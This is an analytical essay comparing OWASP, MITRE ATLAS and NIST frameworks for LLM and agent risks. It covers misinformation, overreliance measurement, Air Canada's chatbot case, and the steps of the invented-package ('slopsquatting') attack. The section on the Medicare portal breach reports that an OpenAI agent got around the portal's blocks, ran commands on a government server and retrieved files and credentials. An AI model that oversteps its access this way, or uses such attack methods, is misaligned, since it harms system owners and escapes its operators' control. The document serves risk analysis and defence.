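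Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), who lead the agentic list, write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project had already covered excessive agency but needed a second list to go deeper as chatbots turned into agents that plan, act and coordinate. Some of the new entries overlap with excessive agency. Identity and privilege abuse includes agents that use leaked credentials to operate far beyond their intended scope. Tool misuse covers agents that use legitimate tools destructively, so it can happen even when an agent has no unnecessary tools.

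The entry on human-agent trust exploitation covers confident, polished explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions. If the mailbox assistant described the forwarded message as a routine backup, a hurried user might well press "send". Requiring approval therefore protects users only to the extent that they can tell what they are approving.

The agentic list also introduces "least agency". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes this as giving agents the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Auth0, an identity software company, presents it as a step beyond least privilege because autonomy is a new variable. The principle restores what Harang's title would leave out, but it is harder to test than least privilege because a tester can't list an agent's autonomy the way they can list an account's permissions, and somebody has to decide which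 tasks are safe.

The last entry on the agentic list is rogue agents. Sotiropoulos and his co-authors associate it with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and cite an incident at Replit, a coding platform. Auth0's one-line summary is narrower because it refers to "compromised" agents that depart from their intended scope or pursue hidden goals. An agent that exceeds its instructions with no attacker involved fits the description by the list's leaders, but a reader relying on Auth0's summary might leave it out.

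### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct implications were minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

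The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI was training and evaluating internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. Its task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI meant it to use published statistics, according to a company statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The agent had trouble finding the figures. It then discovered how to run commands on the portal's server through the public interface, without a private account or password.

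Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI first notified the government. The agent had read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or credentials. IT-Online's later account lists credentials, but not patient records, among what the agent retrieved.

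Excessive functionality covers much of this. The agent could send requests to live websites when its task was to read published figures, and "fetch a URL" is one of OWASP's own examples of an open-ended function. OpenAI responded by removing the function. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that the models now use a stored version of the web. If a stored copy is good enough for training, the task did not need live access. This was probably less obvious in June, because a stored copy cannot answer a new query to an interactive statistics portal, and a developer could have argued that research tasks required live access.

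Excessive autonomy also fits, because nobody approved the commands before the agent ran them on a government server. OpenAI's later review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, so people could not have approved every step, but they could have required approval for commands run on someone else's computer. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff. Under OWASP's classification, such monitoring would limit the damage but not prevent the intrusion.

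Excessive permissions fits worst. OpenAI had not given the agent an account on the portal. The agent got in through a flaw in a server run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, so a tester who compared the agent's accounts with its task would have found no surplus permission on the portal. OWASP's advice that the receiving system should check every request was relevant, but OpenAI could not apply it to another organisation's server and could only restrict which servers the agent could reach. A tester working from Harang's title might have considered that restriction, but might equally have checked only the list of accounts.

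The definition also does little to explain why the agent kept going. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports Albanese as saying that the portal's blocks had told the agent "no" and that it had found a way around them. Excessive agency covers misbehaviour from any cause, which is useful to a developer who wants to limit the damage but does not identify the cause. The agentic list's entry on rogue agents comes closer, since the agent pursued its assigned goal through actions that OpenAI had not authorised. The published accounts do not suggest that it hid what it was doing or that an outsider had compromised it.

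Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times (*OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*) that evaluations should focus on the paths agents take rather than on outcomes. This would have been useful here because OpenAI's agents also tried and failed to bypass access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. A test that recorded only successful intrusions would have missed those attempts, which were a warning of the same behaviour.

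Even a full record of an agent's actions sometimes does not show whether it overstepped. At the Victorian Department of Health, OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics and details of how the reporting system was set up. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had said that the agents' dealings with websites other than the Medicare portal appeared "entirely normal", but OpenAI later said it was unclear how much of the Victorian information should have been accessible. OpenAI said this depended on the access policies of the state agency that ran the system.

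## What the overreliance and misinformation entries define and require

Removing a model's tools and permissions is the main remedy for excessive agency, but it does little to prevent false answers. Eric, a contributor to iThome's Taiwanese technology forum, notes in a commentary on OWASP's 2026 list that a document-summarising program can invent a passage without special access or tool calls. The harm comes when a person believes the passage or another program acts on it. OWASP has covered this problem in every edition but has changed where it places the fault. In 2023 it mostly blamed whoever trusted the model too much, in 2025 it blamed the false output, and in 2026 it blames the system that turns a wrong output into a wrong action.

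### How the wording changed

In version 1.1 of its list, OWASP wrote that overreliance can occur when a model produces erroneous information and presents it "in an authoritative manner". Harm results when "people or systems" trust the information without oversight or confirmation, so a company whose staff check every answer would not have the problem.

The 2023 text defined bad outputs loosely. It applied "hallucination" to content that was "factually incorrect, inappropriate or unsafe", although an insult can be inappropriate without including any made-up facts. One of its scenarios was a model that unintentionally plagiarises and causes copyright problems, but the copied text might be accurate.

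The 2025 edition made false output the main problem and overreliance a secondary one. Under OWASP's new definition, misinformation can occur even if nobody believes it. The edition dropped the plagiarism scenario, which makes sense because plagiarism is not misinformation. It described overreliance only in terms of users, whereas the 2023 text had covered systems too. In this respect, the entry became narrower just as more companies were connecting models to other software.

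OWASP gave four kinds of example in 2025: factual inaccuracies, unsupported claims such as invented court cases, misrepresentation of expertise, and unsafe code. Misrepresentation of expertise is the hardest to test for. OWASP's example is chatbots that suggested uncertainty about health questions where there was none, so that users thought unsupported treatments were still under debate. Every study such a chatbot mentioned might exist, so a tester has to know how much doctors actually disagree to find the fault. A general warning that the chatbot can make mistakes wouldn't help much, because the user already doubts the medical consensus too much.

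The 2026 definition, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, also covers "unsupported" information, which may be true. A chatbot's answer that gives the correct drug dose without any basis in the hospital's guidelines would arguably meet this definition. Covering unsupported information makes some of the tester's work easier, because comparing an answer with a set of documents requires less knowledge than deciding whether it is true, although someone still has to choose the documents.

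Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project leads, who call misinformation "a system-level failure" because model outputs now drive tool calls, generate code and authorise actions. Invicti describes the 2025 entry as mostly about users who trust fluent output too much. This is a little unfair, since the entry's title and definition concern the output itself, but Invicti is right that the entry paid little attention to software that acts on a model's answer. In Invicti's example, an assistant reviews a company's code and files a ticket for anything that looks broken. The model invents a vulnerability and marks the ticket critical, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

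Under the 2023 wording, one might blame the engineer for trusting the ticket, even though investigating critical tickets is the engineer's job. Under the 2025 wording, the fault lies in the false report. Under the 2026 wording, it also lies in the missing step between the report and the ticket, where the assistant could have run a test to confirm the flaw. The 2026 wording seems the most useful for a developer, who can add a step more easily than stop a model from inventing things.

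The change also complicates the division between OWASP's two lists. *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a glossary page from the vendor CyberSaint, describes one list as covering a model's output and the other as covering a system's actions, but the misinformation entry now covers some of both.

### The recommended controls

OWASP's "requirements" are recommendations until a company, customer or regulator adopts them. The 2023 and 2025 editions each recommend eight controls, six of which are much the same in both. For 2025, OWASP dropped its advice to compare several answers to the same prompt and to split complex tasks among agents. It added user training and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which gives the model documents to answer from. Infosecurity Magazine names two controls from the 2026 edition.

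| Control | Edition | Main purpose | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare several answers to one prompt | 2023 | Check facts | How much agreement is enough |
| Split complex tasks among agents | 2023 | Check facts | Which results need checking before the next step |
| Fine-tune the model (train it further for its subject) | 2023, 2025 | Check facts | Which answers to train it towards |
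| Ground answers in retrieved sources | 2025, 2026 | Check facts | Which sources are authoritative and current |
| Cross-check output with trusted sources | 2023, 2025 | Check facts | Which outputs deserve the effort |
| Validate key outputs automatically | 2023, 2025 | Check facts | What to compare them with |
| Tell users about risks and limits | 2023, 2025 | Shape user behaviour | How strongly to warn |
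| Design the interface for responsible use | 2023, 2025 | Shape user behaviour | What to label, filter or rule out |
| Train users | 2025 | Shape user behaviour | How much checking to expect of them |
| Follow secure coding practices | 2023, 2025 | Limit consequences | What review generated code needs |
| Verify claims before acting | 2026 | Limit consequences | Which actions need the check |

Some controls could be classified under more than one purpose. Fine-tuning makes errors rarer rather than catching them. Part of OWASP's 2025 advice on cross-checking is to "encourage users" to do it, which depends on their cooperation.

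RAG is the most prominent of the factual controls. When a user asks a question, the application searches a chosen collection for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. An airline could use its current refund rules as the collection. RAG works badly if the collection is out of date or the search finds the wrong page, and the model may still misread the right one. RAG can also make an answer faithful to a mistaken source, so the deployer's choice of sources effectively determines what the application treats as true.

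An application can also ask the model the same question several times and treat answers that vary as unreliable. This catches random errors fairly well but misses errors the model makes every time. The research on software packages shows that models repeat some inventions very consistently.

The controls aimed at users are easy to add, which probably explains some of their appeal. A developer can add a line of warning text in an afternoon, but users can ignore it. The 2025 edition recommends training professional reviewers to avoid overreliance, which implies that they may ignore warnings too.

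Before 2026, the list included few measures for limiting consequences. The main example was secure coding practices, which help only when the output is code. *Misinformation Vulnerability in LLM*, a page by the security training company SecureFlag, suggests a more general control. It says the application should check the details of the request, whether the action is authorised, and the actual state of whatever it affects before a tool carries out a consequential action such as a refund, a deletion or a change of permissions.

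Suppose a customer tells a shop's chatbot that a parcel never arrived, and the model calls the refund tool based on that claim. Under SecureFlag's advice, the application would check the delivery record before paying. If the courier had recorded a delivery, the application would stop the refund or send the case to an employee, regardless of the model's confidence.

This control is much easier to test than the truth of a chatbot's answers. A tester can make a false claim about a delivery and see whether the refund goes through. Two testers would rarely disagree about the result, but they might well disagree about whether the shop should trust its courier over its customer, or how small a refund has to be before the check is a waste of time. Help Net Security reports that the project leads recommend building the system so that "nothing important breaks" when the model is fooled, which leaves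 the deployer to decide what is important.

### Measuring reliance

None of the editions gives a numerical threshold for overreliance. Overreliance can be measured as the share of the model's wrong answers that users accept, and underreliance as the share of its right answers that they reject. A company can measure both by giving users questions with known answers and recording which of the model's answers they accept.

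A lawyer who never checks citations shows no overreliance by this measure if every citation happens to be right, although most people would call the habit reckless. The measure therefore works best on a test with many wrong answers.

In a hypothetical case, an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 900 right and 100 wrong. Adding a warning lowers the share of right answers that users accept from 95% to 80%, and the share of wrong answers they accept from 60% to 30%.

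| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 855 | 720 |
| Right answers rejected | 45 | 180 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 40 | 70 |
| Overreliance | 60% | 30% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 20% |

The warning halves overreliance, so a company that measured only overreliance would consider it a success. It stops users from accepting 30 wrong answers, but it also makes them reject an additional 135 correct ones. Users correctly accept or reject 895 answers without the warning and only 790 with it.

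The warning is worthwhile only if accepting 30 wrong answers does more harm than rejecting 135 right ones, so accepting one wrong answer must do more than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting one right answer.

More generally, if the assistant gives *R* right and *W* wrong answers, and the warning lowers acceptance of right answers by *a* and of wrong answers by *b*, the break-even cost ratio is

(*R* × *a*) / (*W* × *b*).

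Here that is (900 × 0.15) / (100 × 0.30) = 4.5.

For a hospital assistant that suggests drug doses, the warning is probably worth it. Accepting a wrong answer might injure a patient, while rejecting a right one might take a nurse five minutes to check in the reference book. For an assistant that recommends films, the warning almost certainly isn't worth it. Many office uses fall in between. If a bank clerk needs ten minutes to look up a lending rule after rejecting a right answer, and half an hour to correct the paperwork after accepting a wrong one, the ratio is three and the bank should drop the warning. But if the wrong answer also makes a customer lose a house purchase, the ratio is far higher. The result therefore depends on whether the bank counts the customer's loss, and the data on users' behaviour can't settle that.

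The term "overreliance" implies a value judgment about the cost ratio. A company that adds a warning has implicitly decided that this ratio is high enough to justify one, even if nobody there has thought about it in those terms.

The formula also shows why warnings become harder to justify as models improve. Suppose the assistant gets 990 answers right and only 10 wrong, and users react to the warning as before. It now prevents three accepted errors at the price of about 149 rejected right answers, so an error has to cost 49.5 times as much. (Users might learn to ignore the warning on a good model, which would reduce both numbers.)

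Targeting the warning better makes it much more useful. Suppose an automatic check flags 200 of the original 1,000 answers, including 80 of the 100 wrong ones, and the application displays the warning only on those 200. The warning then prevents 24 accepted errors and adds 18 rejections of right answers. The break-even ratio falls from 4.5 to 0.75, so the warning is worthwhile even if an accepted error does slightly less harm than a rejected right answer. This is a good reason to combine controls that check facts with controls that shape behaviour.

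The same trade-off remains when software rejects claims. A shop that blocks refunds whenever the delivery record contradicts the customer will stop some honest claims as well as false ones. Moving the fault from the user to the system means the developer sets the threshold, which is an improvement if the developer has thought about it more carefully than a hurried user would.

### Experiments on reliance

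In real experiments, warnings seem to have much the same effect as the one in the example. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran a randomised online experiment with 400 participants. The tasks were logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimating quantities in images. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from an LLM and answered again, so the researchers could see when the advice improved or worsened an answer.

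The researchers tested three ways of presenting the advice: adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain parts, and leaving participants to work out the final answer from what was implied. These interventions reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which means taking good advice and rejecting bad advice. In some conditions, people also became more confident after making the wrong choice about whether to rely on the model.

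This is fairly strong evidence against judging a warning by overreliance alone, since the experiment compared several interventions on two quite different tasks. It is weaker evidence about ordinary office work, because participants had already committed to an answer before they saw the advice. Many people ask a chatbot because they have no answer yet, and they may accept its advice more easily.

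In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan, Liao and colleagues (2025) report a preregistered experiment with 308 participants. They varied whether an answer to a factual question was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with sources. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when sources were present or when the explanation contradicted itself.

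The result on explanations should worry developers who expect a model's reasoning to help users catch its mistakes. The result on sources is more encouraging, and gives a reason to show users the documents behind a RAG answer. The benefit probably depends on the sources being good enough to expose the error. A link to a page that repeats the mistake would presumably make things worse.

### Invented software packages

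Package hallucination is the clearest connection between misinformation and conventional security. Programmers usually install packages of ready-made code from public repositories such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Almost anyone can publish a package there under an unused name. When a model writes code, it sometimes refers to a package that does not exist.

At first this is only a nuisance, because the installation fails with an error message. An attacker can turn it into something worse, in steps that OWASP sets out in its 2025 scenario:

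1. The attacker asks popular coding assistants many ordinary programming questions and notes the nonexistent packages they recommend.
2. The attacker publishes malicious packages under the most common of these names.
3. A developer asks a similar question, and the assistant recommends the same name.
4. The developer installs the package, which now exists, and the attacker's code runs on the developer's computer.

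The attacker does not need access to the model or the developer's network. Recognizing the harm does not require a theory of truth, because stolen passwords and back doors are ordinary breaches of confidentiality and integrity.

Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security tried a harmless version of this attack, described in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (2024), which OWASP cites in its 2025 entry. Models kept recommending a Python package called "huggingface-cli", which did not exist under that name. Lanyado published an empty package with the name, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. That count includes automated scanners, so it doesn't measure how many people were fooled. But the false name also reached human-maintained documents, including the installation instructions in a repository for research by the Chinese company Alibaba.

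*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama, Sakib and colleagues, 2024) is the main measurement study, though it is now mostly of historical interest. It covers 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code generated by 16 models. Of the 2.23 million package references in the samples, 19.7% were to packages that did not exist, and these included 205,474 different invented names. The average rate of nonexistent packages was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models.

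Repetition matters more to an attacker than the average, because the names worth registering are those that come back every time. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. OWASP's 2023 control of comparing several answers would not catch the names that always come back, because the answers would agree.

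Those rates are probably too high for the models programmers use in late 2026, which are far better at coding and can often search a repository before recommending anything. But the attack can work even at a low rate. If assistants recommended packages a million times a day and invented one in 10,000, they would still recommend 100 invented packages a day. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide by a security training company, still describes coding assistants as inventing plausible names "at scale", but gives no measurement.

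An assistant that only checks whether a package exists will catch an invented name before the attacker registers it but approve it afterwards. It is safer to check how old the package is, who publishes it and how many established projects use it, or to allow only packages that the company has already reviewed. Any of these methods will sometimes block a good new package, so the company has to choose another threshold.

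OWASP has not settled on a category for the problem. In 2023 it was a scenario under overreliance, because the developer trusted the assistant. In 2025 it came under misinformation. HackerDNA reports that the 2026 edition describes it under supply chain risks and calls it "slopsquatting", while SecureFlag still uses it as an example of misinformation. Supply chain seems the best category, since the people who can stop the attack are mostly those who control which packages a company installs. The move also removes one of the strongest security examples from the misinformation entry, leaving it more dependent on harms like a wrong refund policy.

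### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known case of such a harm is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. While looking for flights, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of their ticket being issued.

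This was wrong, because Air Canada did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the discount. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that the reliance caused a loss. Rivers found all of these and ordered Air Canada to pay CA$812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

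Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers replied that this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and had not shown that it took reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

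The finding on reliance is the most relevant to OWASP's categories. Moffatt did what the 2023 entry warned against, accepting a machine's answer without checking it, even though the correct rule was one click away. Air Canada could have called that overreliance. Rivers found it reasonable, because Air Canada had not explained why a customer should trust one part of its website more than another, or check one part against the other. Deciding how much checking the stakes called for therefore meant deciding what a company may fairly expect of its customers, and the tribunal decided in Moffatt's favour.

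On its own, the advice to "encourage users to cross-check" therefore looks like weak protection for a deployer. A prominent warning that the chatbot might be wrong could have changed the result by giving Moffatt a reason for doubt, but a help service is of little use to customers who are told not to believe it. Retrieving the fare rules for each answer would have addressed the cause better. Air Canada could also have limited the consequences by honouring the chatbot's mistake, which would have cost a few hundred dollars and avoided the publicity.

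The case supports less than some accounts suggest. The small claims tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada gave it no information about how the chatbot worked, and might have done better with more evidence. The conversation took place the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well not have used an LLM. The decision concerns one traveller's fare, not the "operational disruptions" mentioned in OWASP's 2025 summary.

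Still, the legal reasoning did not depend on the technology. Air Canada was liable even though nobody had attacked the chatbot, stolen data or altered a record. The same would be true in OWASP's scenario, where patients sue the company behind an inaccurate medical chatbot. Rivers could easily decide what was true because Air Canada had written the fare rules itself.

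## Harm categories in MITRE ATLAS and NIST's taxonomies

MITRE ATLAS covers only techniques that adversaries use, so it excludes the wrong answer Air Canada's chatbot gave Moffatt, because nobody had attacked the chatbot. NIST covers failures of this kind in a guide to the risks of generative AI, which is separate from its taxonomy of attacks on AI. The guide also lists risks far removed from security, such as environmental damage.

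### Harm in ATLAS

ATLAS covers an attack from the first research on a target to the final damage, most of which it lists under a technique called External Harms. MITRE D3FEND's *External Harms*, a page in MITRE's catalogue of defences that reproduces the ATLAS text, defines the technique as adversaries abusing their access to a victim's system to further their own goals by causing harm outside that system. The harm may fall on the organisation, its users or the general public. Sub-techniques include financial, user, reputational and societal harm.

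Financial harm is the easiest of these categories to apply because a bank statement will often show whether it happened. *Financial Harm*, a page on PromptRiskDB, which republishes ATLAS data, defines it as a loss of money or property through theft, fraud or forgery, or through pressure to give the adversary resources. The site lists no mitigation for financial harm itself, which makes sense because a defender has to stop the attack earlier.

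MITRE ATLAS defines *User Harm* by who is harmed. The category covers harms to individual victims rather than to the organisation, including financial and reputational harms. If a criminal hijacks a bank's chatbot and uses it to trick a customer into sending $500, the loss fits both user harm and financial harm.

MITRE ATLAS defines *Reputational Harm* as a loss of public trust in an organisation, with scandals and false impersonations as examples. The definition leaves out whether the organisation deserved that trust. If an intruder gets a carmaker's internal chatbot to reveal that the company hid a brake fault, the damage to its reputation counts as reputational harm, although drivers are better off knowing.

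Societal harm requires the most judgment. MITRE ATLAS's *Societal Harm* covers harm to the public or to vulnerable groups, "such as the exposure of children to vulgar content", so someone has to decide what is vulgar. If a prankster hijacks a homework assistant and makes it tell crude jokes, two schools could agree that an attack took place but disagree about the harm. One might report a societal harm, while the other might call it a nuisance because its pupils already tell the same jokes.

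ATLAS's harm categories apply only when there is an adversary. This requirement does not settle what counts as harm, but it avoids many disputes about it. Most bad answers involve no attacker, so ATLAS users do not have to classify them. When there is an attacker, a tester can report the intrusion without deciding how harmful the output was.

Deciding whether someone is an adversary can also take judgment. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (CyberDefenders, 2026), a guide for security analysts, describes the ATLAS case study on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with the public in 2016. Users fed it coordinated abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. The coordination makes this look like an attack, but Tay might have learned the same language without any adversary, from people who talk that way. Similarly, a customer who persuades a shop's chatbot to give an unusually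 large discount might be attacking it or just haggling.

### Techniques that exploit hallucinations and agents

Two ATLAS techniques, both listed in MITRE D3FEND, exploit hallucinations. In *Discover LLM Hallucinations*, adversaries question models to find things the models make up, such as software packages, web addresses, organisations or email addresses. In *Publish Hallucinated Entities*, the adversary then creates the invented thing and waits for victims.

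The attack on software packages works this way, but the techniques cover more than packages. Suppose a travel company's chatbot often gives customers a refund email address at a domain that nobody owns. At first, their messages bounce. An ATLAS technique applies only once a criminal registers the domain and starts collecting booking numbers and passport scans, even though the chatbot's answer hasn't changed.

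ATLAS also has a case study of Lanyado's experiment with the invented package "huggingface-cli". In PromptRiskDB's copy of the case study, the last step is user harm, described only as "a variety of harms to the end user or organization". The vagueness is understandable, because Lanyado's package was empty and there was no damage to describe. HITRUST, which certifies companies' security, lists the same attack as an example of a broader threat, false model output. HITRUST thus treats the false output itself as the problem, while ATLAS treats it only as an opportunity for an attacker.

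ATLAS's coverage of agents has grown quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists new techniques for altering an agent's configuration and for poisoning its context (the text it works from) by planting instructions in its long-term memory or in a single conversation. According to Cunningham and Dotter, one MITRE project that finished a phase of its work in April 2026 helped develop, update or expand more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Akamai's *What Is MITRE ATLAS and How Do Security Teams Use It?* describes two recent ones: stealing the credentials that an agent's tools use, and "AI Agent Clickbait", in which an attacker designs a web page or document to manipulate an agent's decisions.

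These techniques describe what an attacker does with an agent's powers, so a tester can apply them without asking whether the agent should have had those powers. If an attacker gets the mailbox assistant to forward private messages, ATLAS describes the same steps whether or not the assistant needed to send email. This matters little to a red team planning an attack, but it makes ATLAS less helpful to a developer choosing a login for the assistant.

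People sometimes use ATLAS without meeting its requirement that there be an adversary. Akamai, which sells security products, argues that most companies' AI risk comes from how employees use AI tools, and it lists an ATLAS exfiltration technique as relevant to the sensitive data employees submit. An employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot to get a summary may be breaking company policy, but is hardly an adversary. Akamai probably found the label useful because the data leaves the company whether or not an adversary is involved.

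### Mitigations in ATLAS

ATLAS also lists mitigations, which are measures that stop a technique from working. They include guardrails (filters on a model's inputs and outputs), limits on agents' permissions and tools, human approval of agents' actions, and model alignment.

The alignment mitigation in ATLAS, as copied in PromptRiskDB, is to use training methods that bring a model into line with "safety, security, and content policies". MITRE thus includes alignment as a remedy, whereas OWASP dropped inadequate alignment from its list of problems in 2023. The result depends on what the policies contain, so two companies could apply the same mitigation and end up with models that refuse different requests. According to the same text, fine-tuning can also remove a model's built-in safety mechanisms. A clinic could do this by accident while training a model on its own leaflets, so at least one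 failure in ATLAS can happen without an attacker, though it is mentioned only in the mitigation advice.

Under the mitigation on human approval, developers should have a user or other responsible person approve an agent's actions. Its opening sentence, like OWASP's 2023 rule, is not limited to high-impact actions, so following it would be just as impractical for an agent that takes many actions.

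ATLAS has no equivalent of overreliance, misinformation or excessive agency. Its mitigations cover much of OWASP's advice on excessive agency, but ATLAS doesn't name the lack of them as a fault until an attacker exploits it. For misinformation, the nearest entries are the two hallucination techniques, which leave out false answers that no attacker exploits. Overreliance has the least coverage because ATLAS lists what adversaries do, although several attacks work only if a victim trusts a model too much. A table that matches entries across frameworks, like the one in OWASP's appendix, can therefore show which entries are related but not that they mean the same thing.

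This gap comes from the purpose of ATLAS rather than from a general MITRE policy. MITRE's list of software weaknesses, the CWE, includes one that doesn't require an attacker. CWE-1426, which the security company Mondoo reproduces, describes a product that uses a generative model without properly checking that its output fits the "intended security, content, or privacy policy". The entry treats the missing check as the fault, much as OWASP's 2026 edition does for misinformation. It also lets the developer set the standard. If a shop's policy says that its chatbot must state the refund rules correctly, and nothing in the product checks this, the product has the weakness even before the chatbot makes a mistake.

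### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

NIST maintains its own classification of attacks on AI. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, usually cited by its number, AI 100-2, sort attacks on generative AI first by what the attacker wants:

- In an availability breakdown, the attacker stops other people from using the system properly.
- In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system fail at its intended job and produce output that serves the attacker.
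- In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains restricted information, such as training data or the documents a chatbot searches.
- In misuse enablement, the attacker gets around limits that the system's owner has placed on its use.

They then sort by what the attacker can control, such as the training data, the model itself, or the web pages and documents that the model reads while it works.

Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems also fail because of flaws in their design, "such as inaccuracy", but rule these failures out of scope. This limits integrity violations to errors that an attacker causes. If an attacker edits a hospital's documents so that its chatbot recommends ten times the right dose, the answer is an integrity violation. The taxonomy has no category for the same mistake when no attacker is involved, though it could harm the patient just as much.

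The index lists "Misaligned Outputs" among the integrity violations. Given the report's scope, this category presumably covers only output that an attacker caused, although its name sounds like OWASP's old alignment entry. The report's treatment of agents is also limited to attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe how text from an untrusted source can make an agent follow an attacker's instructions, but an agent that deletes the wrong folder after a vague request falls outside the taxonomy.

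Misuse is the most value-laden of the four goals. The restrictions on models vary, but attackers often use the same techniques to get around them. In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues therefore classify the techniques "without specificity as to the particular kinds of misuse" that developers want to prevent. The same technique might get bomb-making instructions from a general chatbot and a rude limerick from a children's one. Both count as misuse enablement because each chatbot's owner had forbidden the output.

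This approach leaves the owner, rather than NIST, to decide which uses are wrong. It has an odd result: if the owner sets no limits, a fraudster who asks the model to write scam emails has not bypassed any restriction, so the request is not misuse in this sense, even if many people lose money. The report also does not recommend how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the application.

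### NIST's generative AI profile

NIST covers inaccuracy in a separate document, AI 600-1, the 2024 generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. Information security is one of the twelve risks it lists, alongside data privacy, intellectual property, environmental impacts and others, so NIST can include false output and misplaced trust without presenting them as security problems. The guidance is voluntary, and the Trump administration has since sought changes to the wider framework.

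Confabulation is NIST's word for what most people call hallucination. It covers false content, output that departs from the prompt or other input, and output that contradicts earlier output in the same conversation. NIST calls it a natural result of how generative models work, so it can occur without an attacker. Some confabulations are easy to detect. If a chatbot gives the return period for a coat as 30 days and later as 90, a tester can see that something is wrong without knowing the correct period.

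According to *NIST Framework Risk Categories* (2026), NIST also warns that invented reasoning or citations may lead people to trust a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues' experiment supports this concern.

Information integrity takes more judgment to assess. NIST describes trustworthy information as information that distinguishes fact from fiction, opinion and inference, and makes clear how thoroughly it has been checked. A tester could apply this standard fairly easily to a train timetable, but it would be much harder to apply to an answer about whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, because economists disagree about which parts of the answer are established fact. The name is also confusing, because "integrity" in AI 100-2 concerns an attacker who makes a system malfunction, whereas "information integrity" in AI 600-1 concerns the quality of information, whether or not anyone interfered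 with it.

The human-AI configuration category is the closest match to overreliance. It covers ways people and AI systems work together badly, including overreliance, emotional attachment, and aversion to systems that would have helped. Including aversion improves on OWASP's 2023 entry because it gives a company a reason to count the correct answers that a warning leads users to reject.

The research note *NIST AI 600-1 addresses confabulation and information integrity but not sycophancy* (2026) points out that AI 600-1 omits sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A chatbot that assures a hopeful customer that a late refund "should be fine" is probably confabulating, but a developer could not learn from that label that the customer's hopes had influenced the answer. None of the twelve headings in AI 600-1 is close to excessive agency either, perhaps because far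 fewer companies used agents in 2024.

### Incidents that an attacker did not cause

NIST has since helped write guidance on agents that exceed their instructions. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures.

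"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take the action. This is the reverse of the ATLAS requirement. When an attacker's email gets the mailbox assistant to forward private messages, the agencies would count the action as instructed, so it would not be a control incident. The case of OpenAI's agent on the Medicare portal seems to qualify, because nobody appears to have told the agent to break in.

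The category is just as value-laden when attackers are excluded, because the operator has to decide which actions are significant and the definition includes "implicit" policies, which nobody may have written down. If a company asks an agent to book a cheap flight and it chooses one with a nine-hour layover, some managers would say that it broke an obvious rule, and others that it did as they asked. The agencies' advice, which is more concrete than the definition, includes giving agents least-privilege access and letting them reach only approved parts of the network. These measures would probably have kept OpenAI's agent away from the Medicare portal.

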